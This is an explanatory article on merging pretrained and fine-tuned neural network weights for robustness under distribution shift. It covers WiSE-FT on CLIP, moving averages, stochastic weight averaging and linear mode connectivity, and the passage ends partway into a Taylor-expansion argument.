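# Interpolating the weights of pretrained and fine-tuned models for robustness

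## What fine-tuning gains and what it loses

Weight interpolation merges two versions of a neural network by averaging their weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Its best-known use is to repair a side effect of fine-tuning. Developers often take a large network trained on broad data and train it a little further on data for their own task. This makes the network better at the task, but it also tends to make it worse on inputs that differ from the task's data, including inputs that the original handled well. Averaging the weights of the original and the fine-tuned copy can recover much of the loss, and the merged network takes no more compute to run than either of the two.

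### Weights, logits and fine-tuning

A network that classifies images takes in pixel values and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z_j is the logit of class j, its probability is e^(z_j) divided by the sum of e^(z_i) over all classes. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

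Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers on a batch of examples. θ denotes the full list of weights, which has hundreds of millions of entries in a large image model. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a large, varied dataset and produces the pretrained model with weights θ0. Fine-tuning continues training from θ0 on labelled examples for one task and ends at new weights θ1.

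There are two common ways to fine-tune a model. End-to-end fine-tuning updates all the weights. The other method takes less compute and trains only the last layer, keeping the rest at their pretrained values. This last layer is called a "linear classifier" because the logits are a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

### How CLIP classifies without training on the task

Much of the research on interpolation for robustness uses CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP's image encoder g turns a picture x into a vector g(x), and its text encoder h turns a caption s into a vector h(s) of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both encoders to bring the direction of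 each image's vector closer to that of its own caption's vector and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

None of this involves a fixed list of classes, but it yields a classifier with little extra work. To sort pictures into k classes, one writes k captions of the form "A photo of a {label}." and runs them through the text encoder. The logit of class j is the similarity between g(x) and h(s_j), multiplied by a constant learned during CLIP's training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. With the constant at its cap, similarities of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" become logits of 30 and 25, which softmax turns into odds of about 148 to 1 in favor of "dog".

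The wording of the caption affects accuracy somewhat. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has a "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine), and web captions are rarely a single word. The template added 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet over bare names, and averaging the vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5.

A model used this way, without training examples for the task, is called a zero-shot model. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. That matched the original ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

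The caption vectors need computing only once for a given list of classes. Together they form a matrix that serves as an ordinary last layer, so the text encoder is no longer needed. Fine-tuning can start directly from this classifier. This is convenient for interpolation because each weight in θ0 has a counterpart in θ1, and θ0 is already a working model of the task.

Fine-tuning is still useful because zero-shot CLIP is weak on many tasks. Radford and colleagues found that it did poorly on satellite images, counting objects and spotting tumours in tissue. It reached 88% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than a simple statistical model fitted to the raw pixels. They searched the pretraining data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. CLIP can handle many tasks because its pretraining data are broad, but it is less accurate on kinds of images those data don't cover.

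### The reference distribution and five departures from it

The reference distribution is the kind of data used for fine-tuning. In most of the experiments it is ImageNet, which consists of photographs, mostly clear and close up, of objects in their usual surroundings. A distribution shift is a difference between the reference distribution and the data the model is tested or used on. Researchers can create shifts artificially by adding noise or changing the contrast, but the experiments on CLIP mainly use natural shifts, which involve unaltered images from a different source. Five test sets recur throughout this literature.

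- **ImageNetV2** is the mildest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new photographs, on which ImageNet models still lost 11 to 14 points.
- **ImageNet-R** holds 30,000 paintings, cartoons, origami figures, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected because ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out.
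- **ImageNet-Sketch**, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
- **ObjectNet** has 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the viewpoint picked at random. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, covered 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet.
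- **ImageNet-A** consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, and estimated that people get about 90% of them right.

### What happens to CLIP

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, on ImageNet and tested it on all five sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

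| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

(The rows are not comparable with one another. ImageNet-R, for example, offers 200 fairly distinct classes to choose from, where ImageNet has 1,000.)

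End-to-end fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, which removes about two-fifths of the errors, but it lowers average accuracy under distribution shift from 73.4% to 68.6%. That average understates the loss because it includes ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet and on which accuracy also rises. Average accuracy on the other four datasets falls from 74.2% to 66.6%.

Radford and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this. When they fitted only a last layer to ImageNet, accuracy there rose by 9.2 points, which they estimated as about three years of progress in the field, while the average over seven shifted test sets fell slightly. They asked whether the gain came from cues specific to ImageNet and whether end-to-end fine-tuning would behave the same way, and wrote that they had no confident answer to either question. The last column of the table answers the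 second. Compared with fitting only the last layer, fine-tuning all the layers raises ImageNet accuracy by one more point and lowers average accuracy under shift by another four.

Radford and colleagues found that a last layer fitted to only 16 labelled images per class matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, the reference distribution, but was less robust to the shifts. It had lost robustness without gaining accuracy, which counts against the idea that a fine-tuned model must give up a little breadth to gain a lot of accuracy. Effective robustness is based on this kind of comparison at equal accuracy. It measures accuracy under shift beyond what a model's reference accuracy predicts.

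The loss is also hard to notice. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, with two learning rates (the size of each training step), one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift. A developer with only reference data to test on would find the models almost equally good and could easily ship the less robust one.

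Part of the explanation is probably spurious features, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but not reliably outside it. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. The shapes of the shell and feet distinguish them, but people photograph tortoises on land and sea turtles in the sea, so the background predicts the answer nearly as well. Fine-tuning on such photographs rewards any weight change that makes the model use the background more. Hendrycks and colleagues found many real cases while building ImageNet-A, including classifiers that associated snow with shovels and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Forgetting may also matter, because ImageNet contains almost no paintings and so the fine-tuning loss does nothing to preserve the weights that CLIP uses to recognise a painted dog. The results in the table are consistent with both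 explanations, so they can't be used to tell them apart.

Researchers still report the same problem in 2026. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, begin by noting that fine-tuning CLIP often degrades its robustness. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning harms zero-shot performance as well as performance on shifted versions of the fine-tuning task. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a gradual process in which a model fits its training distribution better as training continues, while its accuracy on shifted data falls.

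*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports results for a CLIP model that starts at 68.35% accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning raises this to 81.3%, but lowers accuracy from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R and from 50.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A. These figures are almost identical to those Wortsman and colleagues published for ViT-B/16 in 2021, so they confirm the older result but are little help in judging how much accuracy newer and larger models lose.

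AI safety researchers worry about a more general version of this failure. A system may learn a goal or rule that fits all its training data but generalizes wrongly, and the mistake shows up only in situations the training didn't cover. One proposed remedy is to keep more of what the model learned in pretraining.

### The interpolation formula

Weight interpolation is about the simplest way to keep some of it. Take the pretrained weights θ0 and the fine-tuned weights θ1, and form a new list of weights:

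θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1

Each weight in the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned model's share. At α = 0 the result is the pretrained model, at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one, and at α = 0.5 every weight is halfway between the two. This step requires no further training. Wortsman and colleagues called fine-tuning followed by this averaging WiSE-FT. In their CLIP experiments, the averaging more than recovered the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost under distribution shift.

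A model with two weights is enough to show how a mix can beat both of its ingredients. Suppose it tells tortoises from sea turtles by computing

score = w1 × shell + w2 × background

and answers "tortoise" when the score is positive. Shell runs from 1 (clearly domed) to −1 (clearly flat), and background is 1 for land and −1 for sea. Let the pretrained weights be (2, 0), so that the model looks only at the shell. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs moves them to (3, 4): the model has become more sensitive to the shell, and far more sensitive to the background. With α = 0.5 the mixed weights are (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4) = (2.5, 2).

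In one photograph, a tortoise with a domed shell stands in the sea, so the inputs are 1 and −1. In another, a tortoise is on land, but the camera angle makes its shell look rather flat, so the inputs are −0.5 and 1.

| α | Weights | Tortoise in the sea | Flat-looking tortoise on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2, right | −1, wrong |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 2) | 0.5, right | 0.75, right |
| 1 | (3, 4) | −1, wrong | 2.5, right |

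The pretrained model fails on the awkward camera angle, and the fine-tuned model fails on the unusual background. Any mix with α between about 0.29 and 0.67, including the halfway model, gets both right.

The example was designed to work, and it leaves out the main difficulty. Its score is a weighted sum, so averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the two models' scores. The same is true of CLIP when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. It stops being true when the earlier layers change as well, because a deep network multiplies weights by other weights. For example, a network with two layers and one weight in each might output a × b × x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical outputs for every input x, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero.

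## Averaging weights along one training run

As the (0, 0) example shows, averaging the weights of different copies of a deep network can ruin it. The risk is much smaller when the copies come from one stretch of a single training run, because each step changes the weights only slightly and the copies stay close together. Researchers used such averages for decades before WiSE-FT, at first only to cancel noise. When the run starts from a pretrained model, one common version of the average contains an interpolation with that model, even if the developer did not intend it.

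### Cancelling noise

Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, uses a small batch of examples to estimate which way to move the weights, so the direction is partly random. If the learning rate stays constant, the weights approach a minimum of the loss and then keep jittering around it. Lowering the rate reduces the jitter, but lowering it too early leaves the weights short of the minimum. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, trace another solution to David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990: keep the steps fairly large and average the weights along the way. If w_t stands for the weights after t steps, the average over n steps is

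w̄ = (w_0 + w_1 + … + w_(n−1)) / n

A model with one weight shows why this works. Let the loss be w²/2, which has its minimum at 0 and its slope equal to w. Each batch gives the slope plus a random error ξ_t, and the learning rate is η, so

w_(t+1) = w_t − η(w_t + ξ_t), which rearranges to w_t = −ξ_t + (w_t − w_(t+1))/η

Averaging the second equation over n steps makes the neighbouring terms cancel, and leaves

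w̄ = −(average of the ξ_t) + (w_0 − w_n)/(ηn)

Both parts shrink as n grows. With η = 0.1 and random errors of typical size 1, each w_t stays about 0.23 from the minimum no matter how long training lasts, while the average of 10,000 of them is about 0.01 away.

Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky generalized the result in 1992. According to *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026), they showed that the average reaches the lowest possible variance in the long run, even with relatively large steps. *Transport-entropy inequalities and deviation estimates for stochastic approximation schemes* (2013) gives the usual step size at step n as (c/(b+n))^ν, with ν between ½ and 1. The error of the average then falls in proportion to 1/√n for any positive c and b, so the step size needs little tuning. Researchers are still studying how soon this long-run behaviour begins,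 and *Sharp Gaussian approximation for Polyak–Ruppert averaged linear stochastic approximation* (2026) examines the question for linear problems.

These guarantees assume a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have, so the case for averaging in deep learning rests mostly on experiments.

### Exponential moving averages

In a plain average, the poor weights from the start of training count as much as the latest ones. An exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent weights more influence. It keeps a second copy of the weights, μ, and updates it after each step:

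μ_t = βμ_(t−1) + (1 − β)w_t

Each update multiplies the share of all older weights by the decay β, a number just below 1, so the average mostly reflects the last 1/(1 − β) steps, or about 1,000 steps for β = 0.999. Morales-Brotons and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.9999 as the usual range. Storing the average takes about 90 MB for a ResNet-50 and doesn't affect training, because the optimizer continues from w_t, not μ_t. Morales-Brotons and colleagues also tried occasionally restarting the optimizer from the average, but this didn't help because noisy updates soon undid the improvement.

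Results differ on how much an EMA improves the final model. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) found that an EMA did about as well as ordinary SGD. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found consistent gains in accuracy, and greater robustness to wrong labels in the training data. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Izmailov and colleagues compared the EMA with SGD at the end of training, when the learning rate had decayed and the weights were barely moving, so there was little noise left to average out. Morales-Brotons and colleagues stopped earlier. In their example on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the EMA was most accurate after 150 epochs, or passes through the training data, and got worse as the learning rate fell further.

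### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov and colleagues designed stochastic weight averaging (SWA) to keep the weights moving while it averages them. It has four steps:

1. Train normally, typically for 75% of the usual number of epochs.
2. Continue with a learning rate that stays fairly high. It can be constant, or it can fall steadily for a few epochs, jump back up and fall again. For one network the rate fell from 0.05 to 0.001 in each three-epoch cycle.
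3. Save the weights after every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the lowest point of each cycle if it isn't.
4. Average all the saved copies equally.

Networks that use batch normalization need one more pass through the training data after averaging. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network by their typical mean and spread, and the averaged weights produce signals with a different mean and spread, so the pass recomputes both.

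On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of a 164-layer ResNet from 78.5% to 79.8% with the same amount of training as the ordinary run, and to 80.4% with 50% more. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.0%, but this comparison is less fair because SWA added ten epochs to a network that had already finished training.

Averaging can produce an accurate network even when the learning rate is never lowered. Izmailov and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant rate of 0.05 and averaged the weights from epoch 140 onwards. The individual copies were about 65% accurate, but their errors largely cancelled, and the averaged network was 81.7% accurate.

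This is partly because noise behaves differently in many dimensions than in one. A single fluctuating weight often passes close to its best value, but millions of weights are extremely unlikely to do so all at once. Every copy therefore lies at roughly the same distance from the centre, on a shell. The average lies inside that shell, where individual copies almost never go.

### The flat-minimum argument

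Cancelling noise explains why an average gets closer to a minimum of the training loss. But Izmailov and colleagues found that SWA often had a slightly higher training loss than SGD and still made fewer errors on test data. In their explanation, good weights form a wide, flat region of the loss with steep sides, and the test data have a similar region in a slightly different place. SGD tends to stop near the edge of the region, while the average falls nearer the middle.

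Suppose the training loss is low for weights between −1 and 1 and rises steeply outside that range, while the test loss is low between −1.2 and 0.8. A model at 0.95 has a low training loss but a high test loss, whereas a model at 0 has a low loss on both.

In support of this, Izmailov and colleagues moved away from each solution in ten random directions and had to go much further from the SWA weights than from the SGD weights to raise the error by the same amount. On the straight line between the SGD and SWA weights, the loss rose steeply just beyond the SGD end. They also cite Dinh and colleagues (2017), who object that no known definition of sharpness can explain generalization by itself.

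The argument suggests that a central position in the low-loss region should help more under distribution shift, because a shift should move the region further than an ordinary change of test set does.

### SWAD and unfamiliar domains

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on domain generalization, in which a model trains on several kinds of data and is tested on a new kind. In the PACS benchmark, for instance, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven classes and then classify sketches. All the runs fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

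SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) is a variant of SWA that averages the weights from every training step, whereas SWA usually averages fewer than ten copies. SWAD also chooses the averaging period based on the loss on held-out data from the training domains. Averaging starts when this loss first stops falling and ends when the loss stays above 1.3 times its level at the start of averaging (1.2 times on one benchmark). This leaves out weights from before the model has learned the task and from after it has begun to overfit.

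The table gives percent accuracy on the unseen domain. The first results column comes from earlier published work, and the second from Cha and colleagues' own runs of ordinary training.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, published | Ordinary, rerun | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 50.0 |
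| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 |

Cha and colleagues report that SWAD gains an average of 3.6 points over the published figures. The rerun is the fairer baseline, because they trained three times as long on DomainNet, which alone added 3.1 points there. SWAD beats the rerun by an average of 2.7 points and is still ahead on all five benchmarks.

In a separate comparison on PACS, ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy on unseen domains, an EMA 85.5%, SWA 85.9% and SWAD 87.1%. Averaging alone helped only a little, and SWAD's way of averaging mattered more. Tests on PACS and VLCS that removed one feature of SWAD at a time suggest that its choice of averaging period contributed more than its dense sampling. Better accuracy on the training domains doesn't explain SWAD's gain, because CutMix, which trains on images patched together from two others, nearly matched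 SWAD on those domains (97.6% against 97.7%) but reached only 83.8% on unseen ones.

The evidence that flatness is the cause is weaker. SWAD found the flattest solutions in every PACS test, but sharpness-aware minimization, which trains directly for flatness, gained only 0.2 points on PACS, within the noise. Combining the two methods gave a five-benchmark average of 65.5%, lower than SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues suspect that sharpness-aware minimization makes the weights along the run too similar for averaging to help much. They also prove an upper bound on the error in a new domain, but flatness lowers only one of its terms. Another term measures how much the new domain differs from the training domains, which averaging cannot change.

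### How a moving average mixes in the pretrained model

SWAD starts averaging late, so the pretrained weights have no share in the result. An EMA often starts at the first step, with μ_0 = w_0 = θ0. Writing out its first two updates gives

μ_1 = βθ0 + (1 − β)w_1

μ_2 = β²θ0 + (1 − β)(βw_1 + w_2)

and after T steps

μ_T = β^T θ0 + (1 − β)(β^(T−1) w_1 + β^(T−2) w_2 + … + w_T)

The shares of w_1 to w_T add up to 1 − β^T. If w̃ stands for their weighted average, rescaled so that its shares add up to 1, then

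μ_T = β^T θ0 + (1 − β^T) w̃

This is the interpolation formula with α = 1 − β^T and w̃ in place of the final fine-tuned weights θ1. For β = 0.9999 and T = 10,000, the pretrained model's share, β^T, is 0.37. This share is very sensitive to β. At the same T, it is 0.90 for β = 0.99999 and less than 0.0001 for β = 0.999.

The EMA is closer to the pretrained model than β^T suggests, because the early weights in w̃ are themselves close to θ0. If fine-tuning moved in a straight line at a steady speed from θ0 to θ1 over 10,000 steps, the EMA with β = 0.9999 would be only 37% of the way to θ1, even though θ0 itself makes up only 37% of the average.

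### Short runs and decay warm-up

Whether this hidden interpolation helps depends on how good θ0 already is at the task. *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports a case where it did serious harm. Lee and Kang fine-tuned networks to predict the conductivity and stiffness of composite materials from images, using an EMA with β = 0.995 that started at θ0. With 100, 400 and 1,600 labelled images, training lasted 90, 360 and 1,500 steps, so θ0 still made up 64%, 16% and 0.05% of the final average, respectively.

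Lee and Kang then repeated the two shorter schedules without the EMA, and every error fell. For a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 100 images, the conductivity error fell from 0.0723 to 0.0169. For one pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, it fell from 0.741 to 0.054. Both networks had started with a new, untrained last layer, so most of the average came from a model that couldn't do the task. Zero-shot CLIP, by contrast, is already a good classifier at θ0. Lee and Kang did not test for distribution shift, so their results don't show how keeping a share of θ0 affects robustness.

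They suggest decay warm-up as one remedy, though they did not test it. Warm-up starts with a small β and raises it during training. The share of θ0 in the average is the product of all the values β has taken, so a few small values make it negligible. But after a short warm-up, most of the average can still come from weights close to θ0. With β = 0.5 for ten steps and 0.995 for the next 80, the share of θ0 is 0.07%, compared with 64% when β is 0.995 throughout. However, 67% of the average comes from the first ten steps, when the weights have hardly moved from θ0. A gentler schedule sets β to (t − 1)/t at step t until it reaches 0.995, at step 200. Over 90 steps this gives the plain average of w_1 to w_90.

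### Moving averages compared with WiSE-FT

When θ0 is worth keeping, an EMA can have much the same effect as WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues tested two versions of the EMA while fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. The first started at θ0, and the second removed the share of θ0 by starting at zero and dividing the result by 1 − β^T, which gives exactly w̃.

In the version that started at θ0, changing β moved the model along the curve that WiSE-FT traces as α changes. The corrected version improved accuracy both on ImageNet and under distribution shift, so averaging the later weights helps somewhat on its own. Decays of 0.99 and 0.999 made no visible difference, probably because the learning rate had fallen so low that the last thousand or so sets of weights were nearly identical. Interpolating either average with the zero-shot model could improve robustness further.

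Lower learning rates, fewer epochs and early stopping are simpler ways to stay close to the pretrained model, but they all produced models below the WiSE-FT curve. Only methods that averaged weights reached it. However, WiSE-FT is easier to adjust than an EMA, because developers who have saved θ0 and θ1 can try any α after training. With an EMA, they have to choose β before training or keep a separate running average for each value they want to try.

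## Networks that can be joined by a straight line

The averages in the last section mostly combine neighbouring checkpoints from one training run. WiSE-FT averages only the weights from the start and end of fine-tuning, which may be thousands of steps apart. The weights between them aren't guaranteed to make a working network, and for most pairs of trained networks they don't.

### Why averaging unrelated networks fails

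One reason is that the network multiplies weights by weights, as in the (0, 0) example. Another is that the neurons in a layer, each a unit with its own incoming and outgoing weights, have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged but rearranges the numbers in θ.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two neurons. Let R(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. In network A, the first neuron computes R(x1), the second computes R(x2), and the output is the first minus the second. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its output is the second minus the first. The two networks produce the same output for every input. Averaging their weights gives a network in which both neurons compute R((x1 + x2)/2) and both output weights are 0, so the output is always 0.

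A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and nothing makes two runs from different random weights end with the same order. Some methods reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* that researchers successfully averaged two separately trained ResNets with one of these methods, Git Re-Basin, but only after making the networks 32 times wider. Differences in neuron order are therefore a large part of why averaging separately trained networks fails.

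Neuron order doesn't fully explain why error rises between separately trained networks, because starting both from the same random weights, and so with the same neuron order, doesn't usually prevent the rise. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from identical random weights, changing only the order of the training examples and the random alterations to the images. Each network was accurate, but on the straight line between the two networks' weights, error rose to the level of random guessing in every case except a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits.

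### Measuring a barrier

Frankle and colleagues gave this rise in error a precise definition. If E(θ) is the error rate of a network with weights θ, the barrier between θa and θb is

B(θa, θb) = max over α of E((1 − α)θa + αθb) − ½[E(θa) + E(θb)]

with α running from 0 to 1. In words, it is the highest error on the straight line minus the average error of the two ends. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if B is close to zero ("mode" is a term for the weights at which training ends). Frankle and colleagues tested 30 values of α per line and counted a barrier under 2 percentage points as none, to allow for noise. The word "linear" is needed because other researchers had already found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Averaging weights requires the straight one.

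The definition suits two networks of similar accuracy, but it misleads when one end is much better than the other. In the experiments on the largest CLIP model, fine-tuning cut ImageNet error from 23.4% to 13.8%, which gives an average of 18.6%. Even if error fell perfectly evenly along the line, its highest value would be 23.4%, and the formula would report a barrier of 4.8 points. For a pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy, a better baseline is the sloping line between the two error rates:

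max over α of E((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) − [(1 − α)E(θ0) + αE(θ1)]

When the ends are equally accurate, this is the same as B.

### Copies that share their early training

Frankle and colleagues next asked how much training two copies must share. They trained one network for k steps, copied it, finished training the copies with different random choices, and measured the barrier between them. For each k, they averaged nine results, three from each of three sets of random starting weights. CIFAR-10 in the table is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

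| Network | Data | Shared training needed for no barrier |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs (20%) |

A larger k also leaves the duplicates less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 duplicates a full-length training run for every k and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the pattern comes from the shared start rather than the shorter remaining run.

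The table uses error on test images. On the training images, the two ImageNet networks had slightly higher barriers, and Inception-v3 never fell below the threshold at any k that Frankle and colleagues tried. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the general result is that, from an early point in training onwards, the outcome is confined to a fixed, linearly connected region.

### Copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model

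Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a very long period of training, but fine-tuning is on a different task from pretraining. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested whether a straight line can still join such networks. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on each of four datasets: chest X-rays for diagnosing five diseases, and photographs, clip art and quick line drawings of objects in 345 classes. Each dataset had 50,000 training images. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on each dataset from random weights.

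There was generally no barrier on the straight line between two fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model, and some models on that line performed slightly better than either copy. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, which were only slightly smaller when both networks started from the same random weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues also interpolated between copies that were each fine-tuned on a different kind of image, such as clip art or photographs. All three object datasets share the same 345 classes, so either copy can classify images from any of them. They again found no barrier, and accuracy rose in the middle. They concluded that all these copies lie in one "basin", a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. For two copies fine-tuned on photographs, error inside the basin averaged 21.1% and typically stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that. They located the basin's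 edges only along the line through the two copies, so the rest of its shape is unknown.

Language models behave similarly. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5, a text model from Google, and tested 24 evenly spaced mixtures of each pair's weights. Copies that saw the same data in a different order were well connected, and so were copies trained on separate halves of a dataset, which rules out memorization of the same examples as the cause.

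Qin and colleagues also pretrained another text model, RoBERTa, from scratch and fine-tuned pairs of copies from successive stages of pretraining. The drop between copies disappeared after 6,250 pretraining steps, which took about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT, an earlier model. This resembles Frankle and colleagues' finding that the connection appears early in training.

The exception in their experiments was adapters, small modules inserted into a frozen pretrained model. When two sets of adapters started from different random weights, performance fell sharply along the straight line between them, even though adapters contain only a few percent as many weights as the model. Changing few weights is therefore not enough to ensure that two networks can be joined by a straight line if the changed weights don't share a starting point.

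### A finding later stated as a theorem

Neyshabur and colleagues observed, for one architecture on four datasets, that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay in its basin. They did not prove this, but in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) credit them with a theorem that it holds for any two such models, whatever the tasks or training settings.

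Yang and colleagues use this theorem to derive the corollary that the two models have linear mode connectivity. The proof assumes that the basin is roughly convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside, but this is the very point that needs to be shown. A horseshoe-shaped basin is also connected, yet the line between its tips leaves it. Neyshabur and colleagues avoid this gap by making convexity part of their definition of a basin, so one has to measure the loss along the line before calling the region a basin.

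The experiments show the connection only for fine-tuning runs like those tested, whereas a theorem would cover every run. Long or aggressive fine-tuning can break the connection, as a later section describes.

### From the pretrained model to its descendant

Most of these experiments connect two networks trained from the same starting weights, whereas WiSE-FT connects a pretrained model to its own fine-tuned copy. Testing that line properly requires a pretrained model that can already do the task. A network with a new, random last layer can't, so a smooth loss curve between it and its fine-tuned copy shows little. A 2014 study by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues found that loss often falls steadily even between the first and last weights of an ordinary training run from scratch.

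Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP end to end on seven datasets, including ImageNet. On each dataset, the best mixture of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights made fewer errors than the fully fine-tuned model, even on the reference distribution. Error therefore dips along the line between the two sets of weights, whereas a barrier would make it rise.

Large language models provide other examples, because a base model can already solve some of the problems that later training targets. Yang and colleagues mixed the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the first model on long worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, next to the accuracy expected if it rose evenly between the two models' scores.

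| α | Measured | Even rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Qwen2.5-Math) | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 0.3 | 52.0 | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.6 | 51.0 |
| 0.7 | 66.2 | 57.5 |
| 1 (DeepSeek's version) | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Averaged across the benchmarks, every mixture scores 6 to 9 points above a straight line between the two original models' scores, so there is no barrier on average. The individual benchmarks are less regular. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the halfway model scored 91.9%, higher than either original model. On the 2024 AIME competition it scored 20%, the same as the base model and well below the straight-line value of about 32%, but that test has only 30 problems.

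In *Thinking at the Right Size* (August 2026), Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured loss along the lines from base language models to post-trained versions, which had been trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. The loss rose smoothly towards the post-trained end, with no sharp barrier. This rise is to be expected, because they measured loss on the Pile, a large collection of general text that suits a base model better. Generation accuracy and loss on instruction data showed similar trends. The lines also stayed smooth for smaller models distilled from (trained to imitate) both ends.

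### Small changes and nearly linear networks

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights very little. Over a short enough distance, any smooth function is close to a straight line. Let f(θ) be a model's logits for some input, and let τ = θ1 − θ0 be the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, called the task vector. The first two terms of a Taylor expansion around θ0 give

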